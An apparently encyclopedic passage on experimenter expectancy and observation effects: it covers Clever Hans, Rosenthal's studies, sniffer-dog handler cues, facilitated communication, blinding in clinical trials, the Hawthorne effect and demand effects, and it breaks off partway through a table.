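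There were exceptions, such as the keeper in the calendar test. A stranger could also stop the tapping by accident if he stood close enough. Before anyone had discovered the signals, Schillings would ask a companion to think of a number, then try to keep his own mind blank while telling Hans to tap it. To his astonishment, this worked several times. Schillings was starting the horse by leaning forward, and his companion was stopping it with a head movement. There is no evidence, however, that Hans took cues from a crowd.

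### Playing the horse in the laboratory

Pfungst wanted to know whether most people make these movements or only those who had worked with Hans. In the laboratory he took the horse's place. A volunteer stood beside him and thought of a number, usually between 1 and 10. Pfungst then tapped with his right hand until he thought he saw a signal to stop. He tested 25 people of different ages and occupations, including children of five and six. They realised that he was watching them, but none worked out what he was looking for.

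All but two of the people Pfungst tested moved their heads slightly when he reached their number. The exceptions were both scientists, whom Pfungst described as very abstract thinkers, and one of them had repeatedly failed to get an answer from Hans. The direction depended on posture. People who had bent their heads forward usually jerked them up, and people who had tilted them to the right moved them left. Pfungst concluded that the head moves towards whichever position takes the least effort.

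Volunteers' notes often matched what Pfungst had seen. Once he stopped tapping at 3 because he saw the volunteer jerk, although the volunteer had been thinking of 4. Before seeing Pfungst's entry, the volunteer wrote that the tension had become too great to get beyond 3.

Pfungst judged by eye that the movements seldom reached a millimetre. He then attached levers to the heads of four people and recorded their movements on smoked paper, with equipment that could register a tenth of a millimetre. The jerks in 40 of these recordings averaged 1 millimetre and ranged from 0.1 to 2.3. He may have underestimated the movements, or these four may have moved more than most people, since he had picked suitable subjects. He took 0.3 seconds on average to react to the jerk himself, about the same as his estimate for the horse.

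Two of the four volunteers knew something about the movements, and this gradually made their numbers harder for Pfungst to guess. With a student, von Manteuffel, he was at first right in 73% of 90 trials, but later in only 20% of 20 trials. With Schillings, his success rate fell from between 75% and 100% to 23% of 35 trials. Both men were afraid that their knowledge would distort the results, and they became too tense to concentrate. The two who did not know about the movements continued to make them as before. Knowledge did not always have this effect, since Pfungst knew more about the movements than anyone and still found it hard to stop making them.

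Pfungst also found that people could learn new signals without realising it. He asked one volunteer to think of "left" or "right", and showed his guesses by raising his arm for left and lowering it for right. At first the volunteer's eyes moved left and right. After seven trials they were moving down for "right" and, with one exception, up for "left". Volunteers in these experiments said they had paid no attention to his arm movements. Pfungst thought he and Schillings had learned the signal for "no" in a similar way, by watching Hans shake his head for von Osten.

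### What Hans had learned

Pfungst suggested that the signals grew out of von Osten's lessons. Von Osten bent down to watch Hans's foot and straightened up, without thinking, when it reached the right number. Hans got a carrot only if he stopped then. The pins and number words kept changing, but the movement always came at the end, so Hans learned to watch for it. As Hans improved, von Osten became less excited and his movements grew smaller. Nobody had recorded the lessons with this in mind, so the account is a reconstruction, but it fits the way the horse later behaved.

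This explanation is also consistent with von Osten being honest. He charged no admission and turned down a theatre company that offered at least 30,000 marks a month. When Hans first failed with the large blinders, von Osten was astonished and furious with him, but by the next day he believed in the horse's intelligence as firmly as ever. After Stumpf told him the results, von Osten forbade any more experiments, and some series remained unfinished.

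The tests found no evidence that Hans could count, read or calculate. They cannot show what a horse could learn from a teacher who gave no cues, because Hans had never needed arithmetic to be rewarded with carrots. Pfungst warned against drawing conclusions about all animals from one horse that had spent years confined to a courtyard.

Hans had remarkable eyesight for movement. Pfungst estimated that von Osten's head jerked by at most a fifth of a millimetre. If the jerk was still that small when seen from 3.5 metres away, it covered about 12 seconds of arc, a fifth of the finest detail a person with normal sight can usually make out. Eyes can detect movement more finely than stationary detail, but detecting a movement this small would still be extraordinary. Nobody measured von Osten's head with an instrument, so he may have moved more than Pfungst thought, particularly in the distance trials.

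One eye specialist had proposed that irregularities in a horse's lens lengthen the path of a moving image and make small movements easier to see. Pfungst and an oculist looked for this effect in nine living horses and in eyes from two dead ones, but did not find it. Pfungst thought the explanation might lie in the retina or the brain, but called this a hypothesis.

The biologists Samhita and Gross think that Hans deserved more credit for reading people so well, and would like someone to train another horse and repeat the experiments. They also argue that researchers still make the same mistake. They cite a claim that elephants compare quantities differently from other animals. The difference disappeared when researchers repeated those experiments without letting the experimenter or the elephant's keeper know where the food was. This suggests that the keepers had been giving cues, but does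 not prove it.

Some accounts say that Hans read signals in the questioner's face, and recommend that researchers avoid face-to-face contact with animals. But Pfungst found that a questioner could turn his back on Hans and still get correct answers, because the horse was watching the movement of his head. Raised eyebrows and flared nostrils also seemed to stop the tapping, but Pfungst could not tell whether the head had moved slightly as well. Even a placard meant to hide the face became a signal if the questioner raised it at the wrong moment. Using people who do not know the answer prevents them from giving it away by any movement or sound, while a screen removes only the cues it blocks.

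## Experimenters' expectations and blinding

An experimenter's expectation can change the subject's behavior, as it did with Hans, or only the record of that behavior, as when an assistant miscounts the taps. Many experiments cannot separate these effects because the same person handles the subject and records the result.

When successive generations of mice seemed to learn faster, the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov suggested that the experimenter had become a better teacher, according to Robert Rosenthal's *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1963). Rosenthal, an American psychologist, spent years testing whether experimenters influence their subjects.

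### Rats, photographs and schoolchildren

Rosenthal and Fode (1963), in *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat*, gave 12 psychology students five rats each, all from the same strain, to train in a maze. Half the students believed their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other half believed theirs had been bred to be poor at them. Out of ten attempts a day, the "bright" rats averaged about 2.3 correct choices and the "dull" ones about 1.5. In a second study, which used Skinner boxes (cages in which an animal operates a device to get food), the "bright" rats again learned better. Chance alone would produce gaps as large as these about once or twice in a hundred experiments.

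Students with "bright" rats said that they handled them more, and more gently, and Rosenthal suggested very tentatively that this helped the rats learn. If so, the students' expectations changed the rats' actual performance. Unlike Hans's questioners, the students may not have signalled the right response.

Twelve trainers is a small sample, though, and the students scored their own rats. Rosenthal knew that some students had cheated, but the ones he caught had "dull" rats and had prodded them or invented data, which tended to narrow the gap between "bright" and "dull" rats. The students also wanted their rats to learn quickly, because they could not move on until the rats had finished, yet those who expected dull rats still got poor results. When Rosenthal told one class about the deception, the students with "dull" rats were intrigued that he had fooled the others, but insisted that their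 own rats really were dull.

Rosenthal found larger effects with people. In three experiments, 30 student experimenters showed about 375 volunteers photographs of faces and asked them to rate, on a scale from −10 to +10, whether the person in each photograph had recently failed or succeeded. Most people would have rated the faces as neutral. Half the experimenters expected an average rating of +5 and half expected −5, but all read out the same instructions. In each experiment, every experimenter who expected high ratings obtained a higher average than any who expected low ones.

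The difference already appeared with the first photograph, before an experimenter could have encouraged one kind of answer by reacting to it. The volunteers must therefore have picked up any cues while the experimenter was greeting, seating and instructing them. Putting experimenters behind a screen greatly weakened the effect, but tone of voice alone was probably enough to produce some of it.

Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, objected that these students had not run experiments, because each collected ratings under only one condition. An expectation that raises every rating equally would cancel out when an experimenter compares two conditions. Chow therefore told 20 students to expect an average rating of +5, 0 or −5, then had them show both smiling and sad faces to 146 people. Smiling faces scored higher than sad ones by 4.06, 4.21 and 3.33 points in the three groups,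 and these gaps did not differ reliably. The overall ratings did not follow the students' expectations either. Chow anticipated the reply that a neutral face leaves more room for suggestion than a smiling one. His result is therefore better evidence about clear-cut judgements than about ambiguous ones.

Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson tested the idea in a Californian primary school for *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968). They told teachers that a test had identified about a fifth of the pupils as likely to make unusual progress, but they had picked the names at random. After a year, the named children had gained about 12 IQ points and the others about 8. Most of the difference came from the first two grades, with little among older children. Critics pointed out that the IQ test was poorly suited to the youngest pupils and that some of their starting scores were too low to be believable.

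Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed the next 35 years of research in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005). They concluded that teachers' expectations affect pupils, but the effects are usually small and tend to fade instead of building up from year to year. Effects may be larger for pupils from stigmatised groups, and it remains unclear whether expectations change intelligence. They also argued that teachers' expectations predict results mainly because teachers judge their pupils accurately. A strong link between teachers' expectations and pupils' results is therefore poor evidence of an expectancy effect unless researchers assigned the expectations at random, as in the 1968 study.

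### Sniffer dogs

In most American states, police may search a car if a certified drug dog "alerts" to it, usually by sitting or barking. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) tested 18 dogs with their handlers in a church, which they chose because it was unlikely ever to have held drugs or explosives. Each team searched four rooms twice. The researchers told the handlers that a room might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper marked the scent in two of the rooms. They also hid sausage and tennis balls as decoys in two rooms, one of which had the paper too. There were no drugs or explosives in any of the rooms, so every alert was a mistake.

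The handlers reported 225 alerts in 144 searches. In the rooms with red paper, they reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else, and UC Davis (2011), the researchers' university, stressed that the paper attracted more alerts than the sausage and tennis balls did. However, the average number of alerts did not differ between the four kinds of room, though searches with no alerts were more common where there was no paper. The paper clearly affected where handlers reported alerts. It is harder to tell how many of the 225 alerts came from the handlers' beliefs, because the researchers never told any handler that a room was empty.

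DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, pointed out that the handlers decided what counted as an alert and that nobody separately observed the dogs. A handler could plausibly have prompted the dog to sit by lingering near the red paper, or mistaken an ordinary sniff for an alert. In interviews for *Insights from the field*, handlers said that a dog's response can be subtle or ambiguous and that reading it takes judgement. Lisa Lit, a former dog handler, wanted to repeat the study with video, but trainers would not cooperate because they felt that she had tricked them.

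DeChant and colleagues filmed 20 professional dog-handler teams and 39 that competed in scent-detection sports. Two rooms contained one target each and a third contained none. Half the handlers knew that there were exactly two targets, and the rest didn't know the number. In the empty room, sport teams whose handlers didn't know the number searched for 69 seconds longer than those whose handlers did, and their dogs looked back at the handler about three times as often. But false alerts were no more common in either the sport or the professional teams when handlers didn't know the number. Two of the eight sport handlers who had found both targets, and knew there were no more, still called an alert in the empty room.

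This does not contradict Lit's finding, because DeChant and colleagues gave nobody a strong reason to believe that a scent was present. In a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups reported similar expectations about the third room. The study shows that a handler's knowledge can change how a team searches without changing how often it gives a false alert.

Evaluators can give cues too. Quigley-McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening operational performance in canine detection teams with double-blind certification testing*, analysed six years of tests on 133 narcotics teams. When the evaluator knew where the drugs were, teams passed 94% of their first vehicle searches and 100% of their first luggage searches. When neither evaluator nor handler knew the number or location of the targets, the rates fell to 72% and 88%. Some of the drop may have occurred because teams were unfamiliar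 with the harder procedure, since many that failed passed on their second try. DeChant and colleagues found no such drop when their evaluator turned to face a wall, but she was a researcher who knew about unintentional cues and had no stake in whether a dog passed.

### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a person who cannot speak while that person types. The method spread in the early 1990s, when people with severe autism or intellectual disabilities seemed to be using it to write fluent sentences. Families and teachers needed to know whether the person or the facilitator was choosing the letters.

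Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz (1993) tested facilitated communication with 12 clients and 9 facilitators at a centre in New York State. They used a T-shaped screen to show the client and the facilitator separate pictures (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014, *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*). The pairs typed correct names when both people saw the same picture. When the pictures differed, the only correct names they typed were for the facilitator's picture. The researchers had expected to find at least some genuine communication, according to the critics' article *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, so the results went against their expectations.

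Trials in which the client and facilitator see different pictures are more informative than trials in which the facilitator sees nothing. A client who fails when the facilitator sees nothing might be nervous or dislike the test, much as Hans's admirers said that he lost respect for questioners who did not know the answer. But neither would explain why a client who saw a cup would type "key" when only the facilitator had seen a key.

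Education Week (1994) reported an objection from Arthur Schawlow, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist with an autistic son. He said that not everyone can name things under stress, and that showing facilitators a different picture distracted them. He cited four unpublished studies with better results, in which clients rehearsed and nobody distracted the facilitators. Trouble with naming cannot fully explain the failures, because the same pairs named pictures correctly when both people had seen them.

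Other researchers avoided the distraction. In a study whose abstract appears on the website Behaviorist Book Club, they showed each of 23 people a picture of a familiar object and named it aloud while the facilitator was out of the room. The facilitator then came back and helped the person type the object's name. Each person worked in their usual setting with a facilitator of their choice, and had three attempts on each of two days. None of the 23 could accurately name the pictures.

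Facilitators appear to have been sincere. Saloviita and colleagues describe them as unaware that they were writing the messages and surprised by the evidence. Facilitators had more influence than Hans's questioners, who controlled only when the horse started and stopped. A facilitator with a hand on the client's arm could supply a whole sentence, and even a perfectly accurate record of the keystrokes would then reflect the facilitator's thoughts.

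### A light beam and a stopwatch

Doyen and colleagues measured both kinds of distortion in one experiment. They repeated a famous 1996 study by the psychologists Bargh, Chen and Burrows, who had asked students to unscramble sentences. An assistant with a stopwatch then timed the students as they walked down the corridor, and those whose sentences contained words associated with old age walked more slowly. Psychologists call this priming: exposure to an idea affects later behaviour, supposedly without the person noticing.

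Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, first repeated the study on 120 students, using hidden infrared beams to time them and experimenters who did not know which words each student had received. The students who had seen the old-age words took 6.27 seconds and the others took 6.39, not a reliable difference.

The researchers then recruited ten new experimenters to test five students each. In an hour-long briefing, they persuaded half the experimenters that the old-age words would slow people down and the other half that the words would speed people up. An accomplice posing as the first student behaved as predicted. This time the experimenters knew who had seen which words. The researchers told them that the infrared equipment was unreliable and asked them to use a stopwatch as well.

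| What experimenters expected of the old-age words | Timer | Old-age words | Neutral words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Infrared | 6.95 s | 6.52 s | +0.43 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s | +0.52 s |
| Faster walking | Infrared | 6.07 s | 6.01 s | +0.06 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s | −0.63 s |

When experimenters expected slow walking, the beams showed that students walked more slowly after the old-age words. When experimenters expected fast walking, the beams showed no reliable difference in speed, but the stopwatches showed a gap of more than half a second in the expected direction. With stopwatches alone, the researchers would have concluded that experimenters' expectations could make people walk faster or slower.

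The experimenters' expectations did not produce the slow walking entirely by themselves. If they had, the old-age words should have made students walk faster when the experimenters expected them to. Doyen and colleagues suggest that students slowed down only when the words and the experimenter's manner both encouraged it. However, they did not observe what the experimenters did differently, and 50 students divided among four conditions is a small sample. They also treated the students as independent, although each experimenter tested five of them. They checked for similarities among students who shared an experimenter and found no reliable ones, but with ten experimenters the check could easily miss some.

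Doyen and colleagues worried that the experimenter in John Bargh's study could have learned a student's condition by glancing at the sentences, which they had found easy to do by accident in their own study. Bargh replied in 2012 that the experimenter had not known which words each student received. If so, expectations based on those words could not have produced his result.

### Who needs to be kept ignorant

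The beams in Doyen and colleagues' study kept experimenters' expectations from biasing the recorded times, but not from affecting how participants walked. To prevent both problems, researchers use blinding, which means keeping people ignorant of facts that could bias them. Suppose doctors are testing a painkiller on 200 patients. A computer assigns each patient at random to the drug or to a placebo, an inactive tablet that looks the same. A pharmacist who never meets the patients fills numbered bottles and keeps the list of what each contains until the trial is over.

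A trial is usually called single-blind if the patients do not know which tablet they are taking but the doctors do. Patients' hopes then cannot favour the drug over the placebo. Patients on the placebo also have less reason to drop out or look for treatment elsewhere. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review that found more dropouts among control patients than treated ones when patients knew their group. But doctors who know which patients are taking the drug may still give them more attention or encouragement.

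In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting which treatment, so the doctors cannot give it away and have no reason to treat the groups differently. The terms can mean something else in other fields. For dog tests, NIST's *Double-Blind Assessment* requires that neither the handler nor the assessor know where the scent is, or whether there is one. In a single-blind dog test, the assessor knows.

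Some treatments cannot be hidden. A surgeon knows which operation she performed, and patients know whether they have been doing physiotherapy. Researchers can still blind the assessor, the person who judges the outcome, for instance by sending unlabelled X-rays to a specialist in another hospital. This keeps the assessor's expectations from biasing the judgement, but patients may still recover differently because of what they or their doctors believe. Patients who rate their own pain are themselves the assessors, so blinding the nurse who writes down their scores does not help.

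Researchers often leave out even this protection. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, looked at 258 trials that four leading medical journals published in 2010. In 152 of them, at least some patients or staff knew the treatment. Of those, 125 had outcomes that someone had to assess, and blinded assessors were uncommon.

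### Two assessors for the same patient

The most direct way to test how knowing the treatment affects an assessor's judgment is to have two people assess the same patient, only one of whom knows the treatment. In a Canadian multiple sclerosis trial described by Noseworthy and colleagues in 1994, neurologists who knew the treatments saw an apparent benefit from one of them, but neurologists who examined the same patients without knowing saw none.

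The Danish researcher Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and his colleagues collected trials of this kind. For outcomes that assessors had to judge as one of two results, such as "improved" or "not improved", they calculated the treatment's odds ratio twice, once from each set of assessors. An odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome with and without the treatment, so a value below 1 favours the treatment. The researchers then divided the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one. The average result was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), according to the review *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*. If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, for example, unblinded assessors would typically find about 0.51 in the same patients.

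Hróbjartsson's team found similar but smaller exaggerations in two other kinds of judgement. On rating scales, unblinded assessors overstated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations. For the time until an event such as a relapse, the corresponding ratio was 0.73. Differences between patients cannot explain these gaps, because the blinded and unblinded assessors saw the same patients.

According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, the team also found that patients who knew their treatment exaggerated its benefit by 0.56 standard deviations, and by more in trials of invasive procedures. This figure could combine changes in how patients felt and in how they described it.

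### Why comparisons between trials find less

Helene Moustgaard and colleagues, including Hróbjartsson, reached a different result in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020). They examined 142 sets of trials of similar treatments, 1,153 trials in all, and compared blinded with unblinded trials within each set. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18) for blinding assessors who judged subjective outcomes, and 0.91 (interval 0.61 to 1.34) for blinding patients who reported their own symptoms. They found no evidence that blinding made a difference on average.

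The result for patients is too imprecise to conflict with the earlier work, since its interval runs from a large exaggeration to a moderate effect in the other direction. The result for assessors is more puzzling, because its interval lies entirely above 0.64.

Both results can hold because Moustgaard's team compared blinded trials with unblinded ones, not blinded and unblinded assessments of the same patient. Their comparison combines the effect of blinding with every other difference between the two groups of trials. Suppose that knowing the treatment multiplies the odds ratio by 0.8, which exaggerates the benefit. If the unblinded trials also enrolled patients who responded less well, and this multiplied the odds ratio by 1.25, the two effects would cancel and blinding would seem to have no effect. Nobody has shown that this happened, but researchers do not choose at random which trials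 to blind.

Poor reporting could also hide an effect. If a journal article doesn't clearly state who was blinded, a reviewer may put a blinded trial in the unblinded group, which makes the two groups look more alike.

Hróbjartsson's trials may be unusual in the opposite way. Researchers pay for two assessors mainly when they worry that judgement will sway the result, so these trials probably contain outcomes that are especially easy to bias. Many individual trials can also be biased even when the average is near 1, because some assessors hope that a new drug will work and others distrust it, and their errors can cancel across a thousand trials.

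The effect of blinding also depends on whose knowledge can influence the outcome. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* compared 224 trials in dentistry and oral health and found that benefits were 0.19 standard deviations larger when patients and assessors were not both blinded. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* examined 858 trials and found that blinding the assessors made no difference (a ratio of 1.00), even for subjective harms. But excluding trials with no recorded harms, the ratio was 0.64 for unblinded patients and 0.68 for unblinded doctors and nurses, so the drugs looked safer in the unblinded trials. A likely reason is that assessors learn of a side effect only if the patient mentions it or a doctor asks.

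Moustgaard and colleagues said that blinding might matter less than people think, or that their method might have missed its effect, and they advised researchers to keep blinding their trials. The paired assessments are better evidence that knowing the treatment can bias a judgement, but the comparison between trials is a reason not to assume that every unblinded trial exaggerates by a third.

### How blinding fails

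A treatment's side effects can undo blinding by revealing who received it. If a painkiller causes a dry mouth and the placebo does not, patients can work out which they have taken, and so can a nurse who hears them complain. To make this harder, some researchers use a placebo that causes a similar side effect.

Researchers can test the blinding by asking everyone at the end of a trial to guess who received which treatment. If half of the patients in a painkiller trial took the drug, random guesses should be right about half the time. Suppose that 70 out of 100 patients guess correctly. A side effect such as dry mouth may have revealed the drug, but patients may also have guessed "drug" because their pain went away. An effective painkiller would lead to many correct guesses even if nobody could tell who had taken it before it worked. The answers are easier to interpret if researchers ask early,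 before any benefit appears.

Experimenters can also pass on their expectations through assistants who don't know them. Rosenthal led 14 experimenters to expect high or low ratings of the photographs, then had each hire and train two assistants. Nobody told the assistants what to expect. Yet the more an experimenter had biased his own volunteers, the more his assistants tended to bias theirs, with a correlation of 0.67. Hiring assistants who don't know the hypothesis is therefore not enough to prevent bias if the person training them knows it.

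Early results can have a similar influence. In another of Rosenthal's experiments, the first two volunteers were accomplices who gave either the ratings the experimenter expected or the opposite. The next four were real volunteers, but their ratings tended to follow the same pattern. Someone who starts with no expectation could form one after a few cases, which is a good reason to hide the scores from the people collecting them.

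A tester who does not know the answer may still guess it. Fred Helfers, a retired police dog handler, rolls dice to decide which cars or suitcases will contain drugs, so that handlers cannot find a pattern. Sometimes the dice leave several tests in a row without drugs. He told NPR for *Eliminating Police Bias When Handling Drug-Sniffing Dogs* (2017) that some new teams failed one such sequence. The handlers were sure there were drugs somewhere and kept searching the car until they thought they saw an alert. They were properly blinded, but they still expected drugs because tests usually include them.

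### What automation removes

Rosenthal recommended taking the experimenter out of the room where possible. If a machine plays the same recorded instructions to every subject, the tone cannot be more hopeful for some than for others. *Influences of indication response requirement and target prevalence on dogs' performance* (2022) used an apparatus that lets dogs work without a handler.

Most automated tests still involve a person at some point. In *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability*, a test of explosives dogs, neither the handler nor the chief operator knew which box held the target. The handler stood with his back to the dog. The operator watched by video and typed in the number of the box where the dog alerted, and software then turned on a green or red light. This prevents anyone from steering the dog to the right box or adjusting the verdict afterwards.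 The operator still has to judge whether a hesitant dog has alerted, but can't favour the right box without knowing which one it is.

Automation also cannot remove a cue from the test material. The editorial *Working Dogs* describes how Guest and colleagues trained dogs to detect disease in urine, and how the dogs' performance then suddenly collapsed. The researchers eventually found that laboratory staff had dipped a test strip into only some of the training samples, and that this difference had been helping the dogs. Blinding every person in the room would not have exposed the problem, because the cue was in the samples.

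## People who know they are being observed

Hans could stop at the right number only because somebody showed him when to stop, whereas a nurse already knows that she should clean her hands. Seeing an inspector with a clipboard gives her an extra reason to do it. Changing one's behavior in response to being observed is called reactivity, though many researchers call it the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago.

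### What happened at Hawthorne

Western Electric's Hawthorne Works made telephone equipment and employed about 35,000 people. In November 1924, engineers began an experiment there to test whether better lighting would make people work faster. They studied women in three departments, who mostly assembled relays (switches for telephone exchanges) and wound coils of wire. The old lamps gave 4 foot-candles of light, and over the next two and a half years the engineers tried levels of up to 36. In the last phase, they moved one group to a room with blacked-out windows and lowered the light in steps to 1.4 foot-candles, a level they maintained for only a day.

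A second series of experiments, on conditions such as rest breaks and the length of the working day, continued until 1932. Elton Mayo, an academic whom the company had brought in, wrote up the results, and readers took them to mean that people work harder when they know somebody is studying them. Textbooks later claimed that output in the lighting experiments had risen with every change, even when the experimenters brought back the original poor light. Nobody could check this, because the lighting records seemed to have disappeared.

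The economists Levitt and List eventually found the records in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. In *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2011), they called the usual descriptions of the data "entirely fictional". Output did rise, peaking about 10% above its starting level in the first year and, in the main experimental room, about 20% above it in the second. But it also rose in the other two rooms, where the engineers had by then stopped changing the lights. Output fell in all three rooms that summer, as it had the summer before, so the fall probably had more to do with the season than with the pause in the experiment.

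The legend could have started with a comparison of daily output figures. Engineers changed the lamps on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so every new level of light began on a Monday. Output rose sharply on those Mondays, but Levitt and List found the same rise on Mondays when the lighting had not changed. Saturday's output was always very low. Anyone who compared a Monday with the Saturday before it would have seen an improvement after every change, whether the room had become brighter or darker.

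Levitt and List did find hints of a subtler effect. Output was 3 to 4% higher while the experiments were running than before they began, even after allowing for the long-term trend and the amount of light. But the difference vanished when they compared only days from the same room and month, so something else may have raised output in the main room. They also compared the effects of lamps and daylight. The engineers told the women about each change to the lamps but not about changes in daylight, so women who were reacting to the experiment should have responded more to the lamps. The women did respond more to the lamps, but a typical change in artificial light (one standard deviation) altered output by less than 1%.

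The Hawthorne lighting experiments were poorly suited to detecting the effect of being measured. The engineers recorded output in all three rooms, so comparing the rooms can show only the added effect of the changing lights. The reanalysis removes the most famous evidence for reactivity, but it doesn't show that reactivity is rare.

### Checking some patients more often

Most drug trials cannot detect reactivity, because doctors give the treated and untreated groups the same attention. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of posters and pamphlets meant to encourage flu vaccination. Vaccination rose in both groups, while public health figures showed a decline. Taking part may have prompted both groups to do more, but the researchers had no randomly chosen group outside the trial for comparison.

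In *The Hawthorne Effect*, McCarney, Warner and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned participants in a trial of ginkgo, a herbal remedy, to more or less observation. They recruited 176 people with mild to moderate dementia in and around London. Half had full assessments at home, each lasting up to two hours, at the start and after two, four and six months. The other half had a shorter assessment at the start and a full one at six months.

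At six months, the frequently assessed patients scored 2.0 points better on a 70-point test of memory and thinking than those assessed less often (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.9). Trials of the standard dementia drugs have reported benefits of about this size, whereas ginkgo had no detectable effect.

It is unclear whether the patients' cognition improved or only their test scores. The frequently assessed patients had more practice at the test, although the researchers used new word lists each time to limit this. The scorers also knew which group each patient was in, so their expectations could have affected the marks. The frequently assessed patients rated their own quality of life 1.4 points lower than the other patients rated theirs, on a scale from 13 to 52, while their carers' ratings showed no reliable difference. McCarney and colleagues suggest that repeated visits made patients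 more honest about their difficulties, or more aware of their illness. They doubt that taking part in a study improves anyone's cognition. If they are right, the extra visits improved the test scores but left the patients' cognition much as it was.

### Hand washing with and without an auditor

Many hospitals check hand hygiene by sending auditors to watch the staff. Electronic systems can count how often people use soap or alcohol rub whether or not an auditor is there. As long as staff pay no attention to the electronics, these counts show the average without an observer, which is usually unknown.

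Srigley, Furness and colleagues used such a system for eight months in two units of a Canadian hospital (*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, 2014). Staff cleaned their hands about three times as often in hallways where they could see an auditor as when no auditor was visible. The increase came after the auditors arrived, so it probably wasn't because they had turned up at busy moments. Some of the increase could still have come from people cleaning their hands in the hallway instead of inside a patient's room.

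A Brazilian study, *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, measured how often staff cleaned their hands when they should have. With human observers in the room, the electronic system recorded a rate of 70.6% and the observers recorded 64.7%, so the observers were not inflating the rate. With no observers present, the system recorded 40.3%. However, that lower figure covers all hours of the day and night, and staff may be less careful at night for reasons unrelated to being observed.

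In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026), a student openly observed two rooms in a German intensive care unit from 6:30 to 9:00 on ten mornings. Staff cleaned their hands 3.9 times per patient per hour on those mornings, compared with 2.6 times in the same rooms at the same time of day on mornings without an observer. The rate dropped back as soon as the observation ended. Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, also found that the effect did not last long.

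The student saw staff follow the rules on 70% of occasions. Rahe and colleagues estimate that compliance drops by 24% without an observer, so they put the true figure at about 53%. Their own counts imply a drop of a third, which would make it about 47%. They also report that a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80 to 85% in the same unit over the years. Staff may behave better in front of a specialist than a student, although the two might also have judged the same behaviour differently.

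Effects this large are not typical. In *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014) found 19 studies designed to measure the effect, nearly all of them in health research. Twelve found statistically significant evidence of it, two were probably too small to detect it, and five found none. Fourteen had yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether somebody voted, and together these gave an odds ratio of 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). An effect of that size would raise a rate of 50% to about 54%. The odds ratio was 1.21 in studies of people who knew they were being observed or studied, and 1.07 in studies where people only answered questions.

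McCambridge and colleagues warn against relying on these averages, because the studies differed so much in their methods and participants. The usual explanation is that people work out what researchers expect and conform to it. Many of the positive results fit this explanation, but if it were correct, many of the studies that found no effect should have found one. Questions can also change behaviour by making people think. A patient who fills in a questionnaire about a cancer test may be considering the test for the first time, and may then decide to have it for her own reasons. The reviewers found no single effect that deserved the name "Hawthorne", and McCambridge later helped to propose the broader term "research participation effects".

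### Guessing what the researcher wants

In 1962 the American psychologist Martin Orne described how people in experiments often want to be good subjects, which can affect their behaviour in ways that being watched does not fully explain. They look for hints about the study's purpose in the recruitment advertisement, the instructions and the experimenter's manner, and then try to behave in the way that would confirm the hypothesis. Orne called these hints demand characteristics, and researchers call the resulting change in behaviour a demand effect.

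The design of a study can create a demand effect even if the experimenter's expectations never show. Suppose a researcher asks people to rate their mood, plays them cheerful music and asks them to rate it again. Most of them can guess what she hopes to find. If they report feeling better, she cannot tell whether the music cheered them up or they were being helpful. The guess is harder if one group rates its mood after music and another after silence, because each person sees only half of the experiment.

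Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, distinguish demand effects from the Hawthorne effect and social desirability bias. They reserve the first of these terms for changes that come from knowing that one is being observed, and use the second for the tendency to give respectable answers, whether or not the researcher wants them. A nurse who cleans her hands in front of an auditor does not need to guess a hypothesis, because the hospital has already told her the rule.

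### Pushing in both directions

Researchers cannot see how much their subjects are trying to please them, but they can find out what happens when subjects try harder. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, turned this idea into a method. Let *a* be what people would do on average if they had no wish to please the researcher. The researcher pushes one group to do more, which gives an average of *a*⁺, and another group to do less, which gives *a*⁻. If the pushes are strong enough, then

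*a*⁻ ≤ *a* ≤ *a*⁺

In one experiment, each participant received a dollar and chose how much to give to a stranger. The researchers asked some participants, as a favour, to give more than they normally would, and asked others to give less. The first group gave 43.4 cents on average and the second gave 25.1. Participants who received neither request gave 28.2 cents. A wish to please the researchers might have affected that figure too, but if the method's assumptions hold, the average without any such wish lies between 25.1 and 43.4 cents.

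The range was narrower when the researchers told other participants only that they expected people who saw these instructions to give more, or less, than they normally would. Those groups gave 38.2 and 31.8 cents, respectively.

The method can also test whether a treatment works. In another task, people scored points by pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes, and some earned a cent for every 100 points. The average scores with the strong pushes were roughly as follows.

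| | Pushed to work less hard | Pushed to work harder |
|---|---|---|
| No pay for points | 1,020 | 1,620 |
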